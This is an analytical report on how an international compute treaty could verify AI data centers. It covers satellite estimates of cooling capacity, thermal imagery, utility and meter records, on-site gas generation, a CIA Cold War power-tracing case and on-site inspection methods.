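Epoch AI begins by identifying the type of cooling, because a fan on a cooling tower and a fan on a chiller remove very different amounts of heat. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers blow air over coils of refrigerant and have many small ones, 24 to a unit at Abilene. The analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor space of each unit. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a statistical model that converts these measurements into the heat one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

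IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling plant must also remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power used by its computing equipment. Epoch AI uses the ratio at peak capacity. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. At those ratios, the reference cluster's 130 MW of IT power would mean a total of 156 to 182 MW. To convert IT power to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

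One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by standard industry conversions, close to the model's estimate. At roughly 15 MW per fan, the reference cluster would need nine to eleven such fans, so miscounting by one would change the estimate by about a tenth.

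This close match tests only the step from fans to cooling capacity. A cooling plant may have spare units or serve more than one building, and overhead images don't always show this. If all the cooling is visible, its capacity sets a ceiling on the computing power, but the computers may use much less.

An upper limit on a site's capacity can be enough to refute an inflated claim. xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had only 350 MW of cooling capacity against a claimed 1 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if the true cooling capacity was double that estimate, the site could not have cooled 1 GW of computers.

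The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which also have large fans but remove less heat.

### What a factor of two does to a limit

Judging by product specifications, a unit's actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Capacity depends heavily on fan speed, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains, and analysts cannot measure fan speed from a satellite image. An estimate of 130 MW could therefore mean an actual capacity of 65 to 260 MW, or 50,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents at the reference cluster's ratio.

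If a treaty capped IT power at 150 MW, a site estimated at 130 MW could be using less than half its allowance or exceeding it by more than 70 percent.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and in others they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. But it had tuned the model with the same reference data, so these results probably overstate the model's accuracy. A further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For the reference cluster, that gives a range of 93 to 182 MW, which still extends well above and below the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a site estimated at 130 MW has about a 30 percent chance of exceeding 150 MW.

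| Estimate of IT power | Range at a factor of 1.4 | Range at a factor of 2 | Under a 150 MW limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | 50–98 MW | 35–140 MW | Below |
| 100 MW | 71–140 MW | 50–200 MW | Probably below |
| 130 MW | 93–182 MW | 65–260 MW | Undecided |
| 220 MW | 157–308 MW | 110–440 MW | Probably above |
| 310 MW | 221–434 MW | 155–620 MW | Above |

A verifier can use images alone to establish whether a site complies only when the estimate is far from the limit. If the estimate is between about 107 and 210 MW, the verifier has grounds to ask questions or request an inspection, but would struggle to prove a violation. More images of the same fans would add little, because the main uncertainty is about how the equipment runs. A different kind of evidence would help more, but even a second estimate of 130 MW, equally accurate and wholly independent, would narrow the 80 percent range only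 to about 102 to 165 MW.

The treaty would also have to specify whether the limit covers IT power or total power. The reference cluster draws about 170 MW in total, so it would break a 150 MW limit on total power but comply with a 150 MW limit on IT power.

### Heat, cold and water

The same fan removes less heat on a hot day. In the simplest dry cooler, hot liquid from the data hall runs through coils while fans blow outside air across them, and the heat removed is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the liquid and the air. If the liquid is at 50°C, that difference is 30 degrees when the air is at 20°C but only 10 when the air is at 40°C, so the cooler removes a third as much heat. A hot desert site would therefore need about three times as many coolers as a mild one, and a verifier who applied the mild-climate rating would overestimate the desert site's capacity threefold.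 Air-cooled chillers lose less capacity in hot weather because their compressors heat the refrigerant well above the air temperature.

The verifier can use weather records to correct for most of this if it knows the type of equipment and the temperature of the liquid. Dry cooling also helps the verifier because every unit has to stand in the open air. Operators have a strong reason to use dry cooling where water is scarce, as in most deserts. Placement A could therefore allow a fairly tight estimate, though the correction would differ greatly between the Gulf, with its long, hot summers, and Inner Mongolia, with its freezing winters.

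A cool climate can make the estimate much less precise, because an operator can cool the building with outside air for most of the year and needs less equipment outdoors. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious external fans, although one such data center can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. For such buildings, the verifier has to use the floor area, the generators and the substation instead. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

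Cooling with river or sea water can also replace much of the equipment that a verifier would count. The heat goes into the water, where it is hard to measure from orbit. Teague and colleagues note that satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface.

Placement B is therefore the hardest to generalize about. A cluster in a dry gas field may have rows of chillers, while one beside a hydropower reservoir may have little visible cooling. If the cluster stands next to a gas-fired power station, the verifier has to work out which cooling equipment belongs to which facility. A similar problem arises in the industrial belt of placement C when neighboring buildings share a cooling plant. In placement D the border doesn't affect the estimate, but the military base might share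 its cooling or generators with the cluster, and the base's owner would be unlikely to publish the plans.

### What thermal images add

The number of fans indicates how much computing a site could support, but the site may be idle or half empty. Thermal images can help show which parts are running. Friedland (2025) used free images from the American satellite Landsat 8 to examine a data center in Atlanta and found the building visibly warmer than the surrounding infrastructure. But Landsat's thermal resolution is only about 100 meters, so a large data hall may fill just a few pixels.

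The image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine has a resolution of 3.5 meters, which is sharp enough to distinguish individual pieces of equipment. SatVu claims that the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. If it does, the same technique could test a state's declaration that only two of a campus's four halls are in use. But SatVu is advertising a product, and its announcement includes no operating records from the mine to check the image against.

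When SatVu released the image in December 2025, it also described it as revealing "near-real-time activity". The satellite that took the image had failed two years earlier, and the picture probably dates from 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The article says the site, which SatVu did not name, is probably Riot Platforms' 700 MW mine. A single old image cannot show when a site started up or how its use changed, so the verifier would need a series of images.

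Such a series is becoming easier to obtain. Images from SatVu's replacement satellite are on sale through UP42's marketplace, where the page *SatVu* uses a data center in Abilene as its sample. According to McMillan's *HotSat Uncertainty Budget* (2026), SatVu eventually wants nine satellites, which would pass over a site 10 to 20 times a day.

How well a warm building stands out depends on the temperature of its surroundings. Sunlight heats roofs, roads and bare ground, and SatVu's early images showed large parking lots in Las Vegas giving off heat in the sun. *FusionNet* (2025), a study of Chinese cement plants, reports that researchers who tried to find industrial complexes by their heat had trouble distinguishing them from the surrounding land, which can have a similar thermal signature. Some researchers used images taken at night.

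Night images work particularly well for placement A, because desert ground cools quickly after sunset while a working cluster stays warm. Scher and Thiergart suggest a related test, since a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run continuously. The verifier could compare an afternoon image with one from just before dawn. The test would be weaker in an industrial belt, where many factories also run all night.

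Cloud is harder to work around, because thick cloud blocks the infrared radiation that thermal cameras record. SatVu promises monitoring around the clock "regardless of weather" in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), but its product page lists a cloud assessment for every image. A verifier could build up a regular thermal record of a cluster in a dry region, but in a rainy hydropower province the record would have gaps in the same weeks as the optical one, so the two would not be fully independent.

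Temperature readings also have errors, which McMillan, who works for SatVu, estimated for the company's first satellite. Uneven response across the sensor, heat from the telescope itself and uncertainty about how much radiation the telescope lets through typically contribute 2 to 2.5 kelvin each. If these errors are independent, they combine to almost 4 kelvin, and this does not yet include the effect of the atmosphere. The telescope's errors apply to the whole image, so they matter less when the verifier compares a chiller with the roof beside it than when it compares the same chiller in March and June.

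Even a perfect temperature reading would be a poor measure of how many megawatts a site is using, because most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor. Suppose the reference cluster's buildings and equipment cover 100,000 square meters, and their surfaces are on average 10 kelvin warmer than when the site is idle. They would radiate about 6 MW more, less than 4 percent of the 170 MW the site has to release. Small changes in wind or cooling could also alter the surface temperature without any change in computing. Thermal images are therefore much better for identifying which halls are running than for measuring how much power they draw.

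### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists used two sites to test what satellite images add to public information. Its study of Ajman concerns timing more than capacity. The study used eight images from May 3, 2024, to November 13, 2025, two from Sentinel-2 and six sharper ones from Google Earth. The developer, Khazna, had announced that a 100,000-square-meter facility with twenty 5 MW halls (100 MW in total) would open by the third quarter of 2025.

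The images contradicted that schedule as well as the April 2025 claim about the steel. The Federation's April 3 image was taken 18 days before Khazna's announcement, so that image alone leaves some room for doubt. But images from May 28 and June 10 show builders still laying foundations, and the roof was still in progress in November, after the promised opening. By April, Khazna itself had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." A treaty would need agreed definitions of such milestones before a verifier could call a declaration false.

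None of these images confirmed the 100 MW. Until the cooling equipment is installed, the verifier can check a building's progress and size but has to rely largely on the developer's figure for its power capacity.

The study of xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus, relied on an image from October 19, 2025, when the site was already operating. The image shows both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which have to be modeled separately. Epoch AI's method gave a capacity range of roughly 200 to 500 MW based on the cooling equipment, while the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The range includes the published figure but is too wide to determine whether the site exceeds a limit of 250 or 400 MW.

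The substations allowed a closer estimate. In July 2024 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, marked two of them on a Google Earth image and gave their capacities as 8 and 150 MW. The Federation saw a third in the 2025 image, about as large as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it had the same capacity. A utility announcement from May 2025 supports this. It listed the existing supply as 150 MW, with 8 MW from the small substation and 142 MW from the large one, and another 150 MW due in the fall.

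Substations carry only grid power, so a verifier can't use them to measure what the gas turbines at Memphis supply. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that the site had 340 MW of IT power by June 2026, more than the 300 MW of grid supply the utility announced.

### Places with permits and places without

A public utility had published the size of a substation, which helped improve the Memphis estimate. In much of the United States, a verifier could use many similar documents. Operators usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit shows how many generators there are and how powerful each one is. Applications for gas turbines may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The combined capacity of backup generators often matches a site's peak power, but at the largest AI data centers it increasingly falls well short, so even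 a precise permit can lead a verifier to underestimate the site's power.

Estimates have smaller errors when enough documents are available. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene, including company statements, cooling equipment and chip counts. They gave figures from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* estimated about 850 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the electricity supply. A company filing indicated at least 830 MW for the AI servers alone.

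Permits describe plans, though, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and a verifier who relied on its permits would have expected more capacity than Microsoft built. Images show what has been built, and permits can help a verifier interpret them and may indicate what is planned next.

Elsewhere the verifier may have little besides images. The Federation recommends satellite monitoring particularly for less transparent countries, and names China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The accuracy of the estimates is also hardest to check in those countries. Epoch AI can test its cooling model only where it has a permit, a chip count or some other reference value, so its error figures may be too low for places that publish none of these. Different equipment or building practices could increase the error without anyone noticing.

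How much information is public depends more on the country and the local authority than on how remote the site is. A verifier may know more about a data center on the Texas plains than about one in the suburbs of a Chinese city. But within one country, a remote site is likely to attract less local reporting, and a border zone or military base may be exempt from rules that would put its documents online. The treaty could require the inspected state to supply equipment specifications for the verifier to compare with the images, but only for declared sites.

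### What the images cannot distinguish

Even an exact figure for power would not show what the computers were doing. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, such as the bitcoin mine at Rockdale. Company announcements or purchase records may show that a building contains AI chips. But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for users, and an agreement that limits training would treat these two uses very differently.

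Images also do not show who is using the chips, because a change of user need not alter anything outside the building. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, about 276,000 H100-equivalents, while SpaceXAI remained the owner.

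## Tracing electricity use on and off the grid

A cluster's cooling equipment indicates how much power it could use, but a verifier has to trace its electricity supply to learn how much it actually uses and when. Satellites can photograph some of the evidence. The rest is in utilities' files or on meters, which the verifier needs consent to read.

### What each kind of access provides

Power lines, substations and generators can be observed without consent. They indicate the most power a site could draw, as the substations at Memphis did, and their construction dates show when it could have started. Lines give a looser limit than substations, because a 220-kilovolt line looks the same whether it carries a few hundred megawatts or almost nothing.

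Utilities and grid operators record how much electricity their customers use, often by the hour. Governments publish totals from these records, but a verifier who wants the figures for one building needs the utility's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten see this as a serious limit on power monitoring in a hostile state. Where the government owns the utilities, the verifier would in effect be asking the government it suspects for the evidence.

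Meters installed under an agreement give the most precise data on electricity use, but inspectors can put them only at sites they already know about. They help indirectly in the search for undeclared clusters, because the verifier can subtract the declared sites' metered use from a region's total and examine what is left.

| Evidence | Access needed | Size | Timing | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
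| Lines, substations, generators | None | Upper limit | When the supply was ready | Nothing |
| Utility and grid records | Published data or the utility's help | Energy actually used | Start-up, shutdowns, daily pattern | Rules out most ordinary customers |
| Meters under an agreement | The inspected state's consent | Power, to within about 1 percent | Down to the second | Hints of training |

US records of data centers' electricity use are improving. On November 27, 2026, the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at 1,400. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal that utilities list customers above 50 MW in a register of large loads, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The reference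 cluster would easily exceed both thresholds.

### Loads that look like training

Most buildings use more electricity by day than by night. A training run keeps its chips busy around the clock for weeks, so analysts look for a large, continuous load with little daily variation. A common measure is the load factor:

load factor = average demand / peak demand

It is close to 1 for a customer that runs at full power all the time and much lower for an office that empties every evening.

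Many other customers also score close to 1. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, along with smaller loads such as cold stores and telephone exchanges. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match because they too are halls full of computers. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) counts 137 American mines. The agency could establish the maximum demand of only 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. The average was about 100 MW per mine, not far below the reference cluster.

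Electricity prices can help a verifier distinguish cryptocurrency mines from training clusters. Miners cut back when electricity becomes expensive, and in Texas they are major participants in a program that pays large customers to do so. An AI operator has much less reason to stop. Thomas estimates in *Bypassing the Grid* that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, which works out to $1,100 to $1,400 per megawatt-hour. Wholesale electricity usually costs less than a tenth of that. A load that stays flat through a price spike is therefore less likely to be a mine. This test requires hourly records and prices that vary, so it doesn't work where the state fixes the price.

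Smelters also keep running through price spikes, because the metal in their cells freezes if the power stays off for more than a few hours. But a smelter has very long buildings and takes in shiploads or trainloads of ore, so a satellite image will usually distinguish it from a training cluster.

### The same cluster on a small grid and a large one

The reference cluster's 130 MW of IT power is 8.7 percent of the load in a region that uses 1.5 GW and 0.3 percent in one that uses 40 GW. Cooling and other building loads raise these shares to 11 and 0.4 percent.

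The verifier can detect the cluster in a region's total electricity use only by estimating what the total would have been without it. Suppose the verifier can predict demand from the weather and the state of local industry to within 2 percent, an illustrative figure. The error is then 30 MW in the small region, less than a quarter of the cluster's IT power, and 800 MW in the large one, about six times that power. If the verifier investigates only loads at least twice the size of the error, the method works only in regions that use less than about 3.3 GW. A better forecast would not make the method work in the large region, where the error would have to fall below 0.2 percent.

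In placement A, the region is thinly populated, so the verifier can see the cluster's electricity use in regional figures if somebody publishes them for that region alone. In the industrial belt of placement C, the verifier can't pick out the cluster's use from the regional total and needs records for individual customers.

Regions with abundant power attract industries that a verifier could mistake for a cluster. EIA found cryptocurrency miners beside large hydroelectric dams, next to a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that supplies one of them directly, and at gas wells whose methane would otherwise be wasted. In New York, miners began seeking power from a dam on the St. Lawrence River in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). The two large mines at Rockdale, Texas, occupy the site of a former aluminum smelter, which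 also had a flat load, and another industry with a flat load could later replace them.

Rapid growth also makes unexplained electricity use harder to detect. Data centers went from about 3 percent of Oregon's electricity use to about 23 percent in a decade and account for 96 percent of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). Ten years ago, an extra 130 MW there would have needed an explanation. Now the verifier would have to divide a large increase among many known data centers and check whether any of it was left over.

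Power plant records can reveal more than regional totals. EIA followed five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where miners had moved in. From 2021 the plants' combined output rose sharply, and a growing share of it was used on site instead of being sent to the grid. A cluster beside a generator in placement B would show the same pattern, even if no utility served it. However, EIA already knew about the mines from press and company reports. The plants had also been running well below capacity, and the change would be less striking at a plant that was already busy.

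### The photograph from Sverdlovsk

In the late 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much plutonium and enriched uranium the Soviet Union was producing. A plant's output is proportional to the electricity it consumes, so the agency set out to estimate the power supplied to three nuclear sites in the Urals. Soviet authorities classified the subject, censored what engineers published about it and restricted travel in the region.

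Lowenhaupt's insider account, *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how the agency's economists estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted ordinary consumption and attributed the remainder to the nuclear plants. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, tried to trace the power lines and work out how much each could be carrying. Managers doubted that either method, or both together, would produce reliable figures.

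In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the popular magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals grid. A diagram of power stations, substations and lines covered the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the photograph cut off part of the diagram.

Reeves started by identifying the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 small generators. Its panel was unusually long, and the pattern of outgoing lines matched a drawing in a Soviet trade journal. According to Soviet publications, two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so the panel at the other end of those lines had to represent that substation. From there, Reeves could identify its neighbors. He took certain dots on the panels to be generators. On two of the panels he counted five and eight dots, matching the number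 of generators a British delegation had seen when it visited those power stations in 1957.

Reeves took five more months to work through the rest. By his own count he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Some of the best evidence was simple. A book celebrating forty years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of a new line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the power station and found that it ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the uranium enrichment plant. He identified the nuclear sites on the diagram by their large substations with no city to serve, and pictures from camera balloons confirmed where the lines ran through the forest.

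In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to the enrichment plant at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and analysts concluded that his estimate was about 10 percent too high.

This success is limited evidence about the reference cluster, because the enrichment plant was much larger. The CIA's 1961 photo-intelligence report *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* estimated the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the plant took roughly 15 percent of it. The plutonium site at Kyshtym was much closer in size to the reference cluster. Reeves estimated its supply at 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent. Clouds covered Kyshtym on the day of the U-2 flight, so the photographs could not confirm that figure.

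American analysts struggled to infer Soviet enriched uranium output from electricity use. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that by 1965 they had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering Soviet enrichment plants but very uncertain ones for the plants' efficiency, and so for their output. They also missed the Soviet Union's move from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges, which need far less electricity to produce the same amount of enriched uranium. A pilot centrifuge plant started at Verkh-Neyvinsk in 1957, and a full industrial plant was working there by 1964. In July 1964, American analysts judged in an intelligence estimate that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely.

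A verifier today faces the same problem, because even a perfect measurement of a cluster's power use would not show how efficient its chips were.

### Clusters with their own power plants

An operator who generates power on site may have no utility record. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that generating power off the grid is a relatively straightforward way around power monitoring for a cluster of any size. It can keep a cluster out of utility records, but a power plant big enough to supply the reference cluster is hard to overlook.

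If the cluster generates its 170 MW by burning gas at 35 percent efficiency, it needs about 485 MW of fuel, or a little over a million cubic meters of gas a day, which requires a substantial pipeline. The 315 MW that does not become electricity leaves mainly as heat through the exhaust stacks. The 170 MW of electricity also ends up as heat, so the site releases nearly three times as much heat as it would if the cluster ran on grid power.

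The local utility could not connect Vantage Data Centers' site in Sterling, Virginia, for years, so in September 2025 the company began running its data center there entirely on eight gas turbines with a combined capacity of 132 MW. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* says that the turbines run at all hours and sound like jet engines to residents, some of whom live a few hundred feet away. The reference cluster is somewhat larger and would need eleven such turbines, not counting spares.

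Plans for data centers to generate power on site became mainstream in the United States in about eighteen months, though few of the plants exist yet. By mid-2026, Thomas had identified 59 American data centers that planned to generate their own power, totaling about 90 GW.

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW |
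| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW |
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW |

The research firm BloombergNEF found that data centers worldwide have about 2 GW of on-site gas power in operation and 114 GW planned, and that almost 90 percent of the projects are American (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026). The Trump administration has encouraged developers to build their own power supply, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. A bill in Congress would require data centers that use at least 50 MW to generate all their electricity on site. If it passed, American utility records would be much less useful to a verifier.

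Three-quarters of the capacity operating in mid-2026 belonged to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at its two clusters in the Memphis area. The Southaven, Mississippi, site that powers Colossus 2 shows how well outsiders can track a power plant that its owner has not fully disclosed. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) included drone and thermal images of the turbines when it was published in February. Cleanview commissioned satellite images that showed nearly 60 turbines across the company's two sites. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on regulators' emails that gave the number of unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2. By the end of that month, the company had agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines at Southaven by 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary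 turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026).

These counts differ partly because they cover different sites and dates, and they can quickly go out of date. The manufacturer GE Vernova says it can install one of its 35 MW trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days. Thomas traces the trend to the first Colossus cluster, which went from site work to running chips in about four months, while Horinger took twenty months. On-site generation can give the verifier much less time to spot a site during construction, and it removes the long power line that would have led to the site.

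Adding up generator capacity also overstates the size of a cluster. The Memphis-area turbines had a capacity of 1,498 MW in mid-2026, and the grid could supply another 300 MW to Colossus 1, for a total of about 1.8 GW. Epoch AI's estimates from June put the IT power of the two clusters at about 1.2 GW. Cooling accounts for part of the gap, and operators also install spare generators so that they can keep running when one fails.

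A site with its own power plant may still connect to the grid later. Meta's gas plant at Bowling Green, Ohio, will have no grid connection at first, but the site is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and Thomas expects Meta to connect eventually. A verifier would have to monitor both the plant and any power drawn from the grid.

### Gas, dams, reactors and solar farms

Placement B could use several kinds of generation, which differ mostly in how much the operator has to build and how closely the power plant's size matches the cluster's. The figures below are rough calculations for a steady 170 MW.

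| Source | What 170 MW requires | What a verifier could see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Over a million cubic meters of gas a day | Turbines or engines, stacks, a pipeline, intense heat | Spare machines inflate the estimate |
| Hydropower | About 190 cubic meters of water a second through a 100-meter drop | A short new line from an existing dam | The dam may be many times larger than the cluster |
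| Nuclear | About a sixth of a 1,000 MW reactor | A short new line from an existing plant | The reactor runs the same with or without the cluster |
| Solar with batteries | Roughly 14 square kilometers of panels and 2,400 megawatt-hours of storage | Almost everything | Other solar farms nearby |

A gas plant built for one cluster gives the verifier the most evidence. Its exhaust is hot, its pipeline leads to the site, and its generators can be counted in a sharp image. Oracle and OpenAI have chosen fuel cells for a 2.45 GW project in New Mexico. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they emit less pollution for a sensor to detect, but they still need a pipeline.

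An operator that uses hydropower may build almost nothing new. In principle, the verifier could estimate a dam's output from the river's flow and compare it with what the dam sends to the grid. But a 10 percent error in estimating the flow through a 2,000 MW dam amounts to 200 MW, more than the whole cluster uses. An old dam with plenty of spare capacity is therefore the worst case for power monitoring, unless the verifier has the plant's own records.

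A nuclear plant poses the same difficulty, but most reactors stop for several weeks every year or two to refuel. Unless the plant has a second reactor, the cluster must then halt or draw on the grid, and either response gives the verifier information about the cluster's electricity use.

Solar power is the easiest to measure because the panels must cover a lot of land and the batteries must power the cluster overnight. At Bowling Green, Meta plans 176 battery containers, together holding 678 megawatt-hours. The reference cluster would need more than 600 such containers. In a region with many solar farms, such as Inner Mongolia, however, the verifier would have to determine which farms supplied the cluster and which supplied the grid.

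Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power monitoring as independent, so a cluster missed by one may be found by the other. This holds for placements A and C, but less well beside a large power station, where the surrounding equipment makes the cluster harder to recognize and the private supply keeps its electricity use out of the utility's records. In placement D, the army may keep the base's electricity use secret, and some of the supply could come from across the border.

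### What a meter could prove

At a declared site the verifier can ask for a meter. The simplest kind reports one total for the day or month, and this total sets a ceiling on how much computing the site can have done:

maximum operations = metered energy × peak operations per unit of energy

At its 8-bit peak, the reference cluster performs about 5.5 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour of IT energy. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore need at least 180,000 megawatt-hours, or 58 days at full power. If the meter recorded less energy than that over the whole period, no such run took place on those chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP could need as little as 1,800 megawatt-hours, which the cluster uses in about 14 hours, so meter readings could rule one out only if the site had barely operated.

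The calculation also requires knowing which chips the site uses. With hardware as efficient as Epoch AI forecasts for the fifth building at Omaha, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 28,000 megawatt-hours, less than a sixth as much. Inspectors therefore have to check the chips on site before they can estimate compute from a meter reading.

Low electricity use is strong evidence of compliance, but high use proves very little, because the site's chips may have been used that month to answer users' questions rather than to train a model. Metering works best for confirming a shutdown. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require operators to power off any hardware whose use the verifier could not check, and an idle hall is easy to recognize because it draws so little power.

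A meter on the grid connection does not record electricity generated on site, and batteries can store electricity for later use. To track the computing, the verifier would want a meter on the cables that feed the computers, and others on the grid connection and generators to compare the totals.

More frequent power readings might help to show whether chips are training a model or answering users' requests. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls within seconds. Analysts quoted by S&P Global describe AI training loads as "volatile, spiky". Hourly averages smooth out these swings, which is why utility records can still show the flat pattern that analysts look for. Answering users' requests produces a different pattern, because the requests arrive independently and follow the users' waking hours.

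Scher and Thiergart think that classifying workloads by their power use is likely to be difficult when the inspected state is trying to deceive the verifier. They consider it more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power use of known workloads on the same machines, but granting that access is a much larger concession for the state than allowing a power meter.

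Even states and companies that were complying would have reasons to refuse detailed readings of their power use. A second-by-second record shows when a training run began, how long it lasted, how often it failed and how fully the operator used its chips, all of which a competitor would like to know. On a military base, such a record could also show when activity was unusually high.

American experience suggests that resistance to reporting electricity use could be strong. In January 2024 EIA obtained emergency clearance to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use every month. The miners went to court, and by March 1 the agency had withdrawn the survey. When it turned to data centers two years later, it began with voluntary pilot studies, asking each of 196 companies to report on at least one site (EIA 2026). It proposed a mandatory survey in November 2026, but an annual one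 rather than a monthly one. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Information is Power* (2026) that Congress should require data centers to report training separately from inference, the running of finished models for users.

The American government has taken almost three years to move from a failed survey of miners to a proposal that data centers report to it once a year. A foreign verifier would ask for far more. An agreement could limit what is disclosed by keeping the detailed readings under joint seal at the site and releasing only daily totals. Inspectors could open the record if the totals contradicted the operator's declaration.

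## Getting inspectors to remote and restricted sites

Satellites and meters cannot show which chips a building holds or what they are computing. An inspector inside can check the chips directly and collect evidence about the computing. But inspectors have to reach the site, which is harder if it is remote, and the inspected state has to let them in, which depends partly on what is next to the cluster.

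### What inspectors would do inside

Inspectors would start by counting and identifying chips. If the reference cluster used actual H100s, it would have about 12,500 servers with eight chips each. Inspectors would not have to open them all. They could pick servers at random, read the serial numbers and compare them with the inspected state's declaration and the manufacturer's sales records. If a fraction *f* of the servers does not match the declaration, the chance that a random sample of *n* servers misses every one of them is about:

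chance of missing = (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the servers were wrong, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent were wrong, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. Assuming each server takes ten minutes to check, which is a guess, five pairs of inspectors could check 300 in ten hours.

Sampling servers from the declared list cannot reveal a hall that the list leaves out. To find one, inspectors compare the building with its design, as nuclear inspectors already do. The IAEA's rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), call for a design review as early as possible. The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widens the agency's access, also requires a map of each site and a description of every building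 on it. At a data center, inspectors would walk through the halls with the floor plan and follow the power cables and coolant pipes. If the cooling plant could serve 170 MW and the declared servers needed only 100 MW, they would ask what the other 70 MW was for.

Inspectors would also examine seals, tags that show whether anyone has opened a door, cabinet or meter since the last visit. Then they would read the records of deliveries, power use and computing jobs. The IAEA's rules from the 1960s require states to keep records for at least two years, which would cover the five months that the reference cluster needs for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The same rules forbid inspectors to operate a facility or direct its staff to carry out an operation. A compute agreement would need an exception to that, because running a test program on a chip is the surest way to confirm that it matches its label.

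### Timetables in existing treaties

Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites, usually under an annual quota. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can cover any facility, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A treaty can also allow inspectors to stay at a site permanently. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had separate rules for inspections and for "continuous monitoring activities", according to the protocol text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

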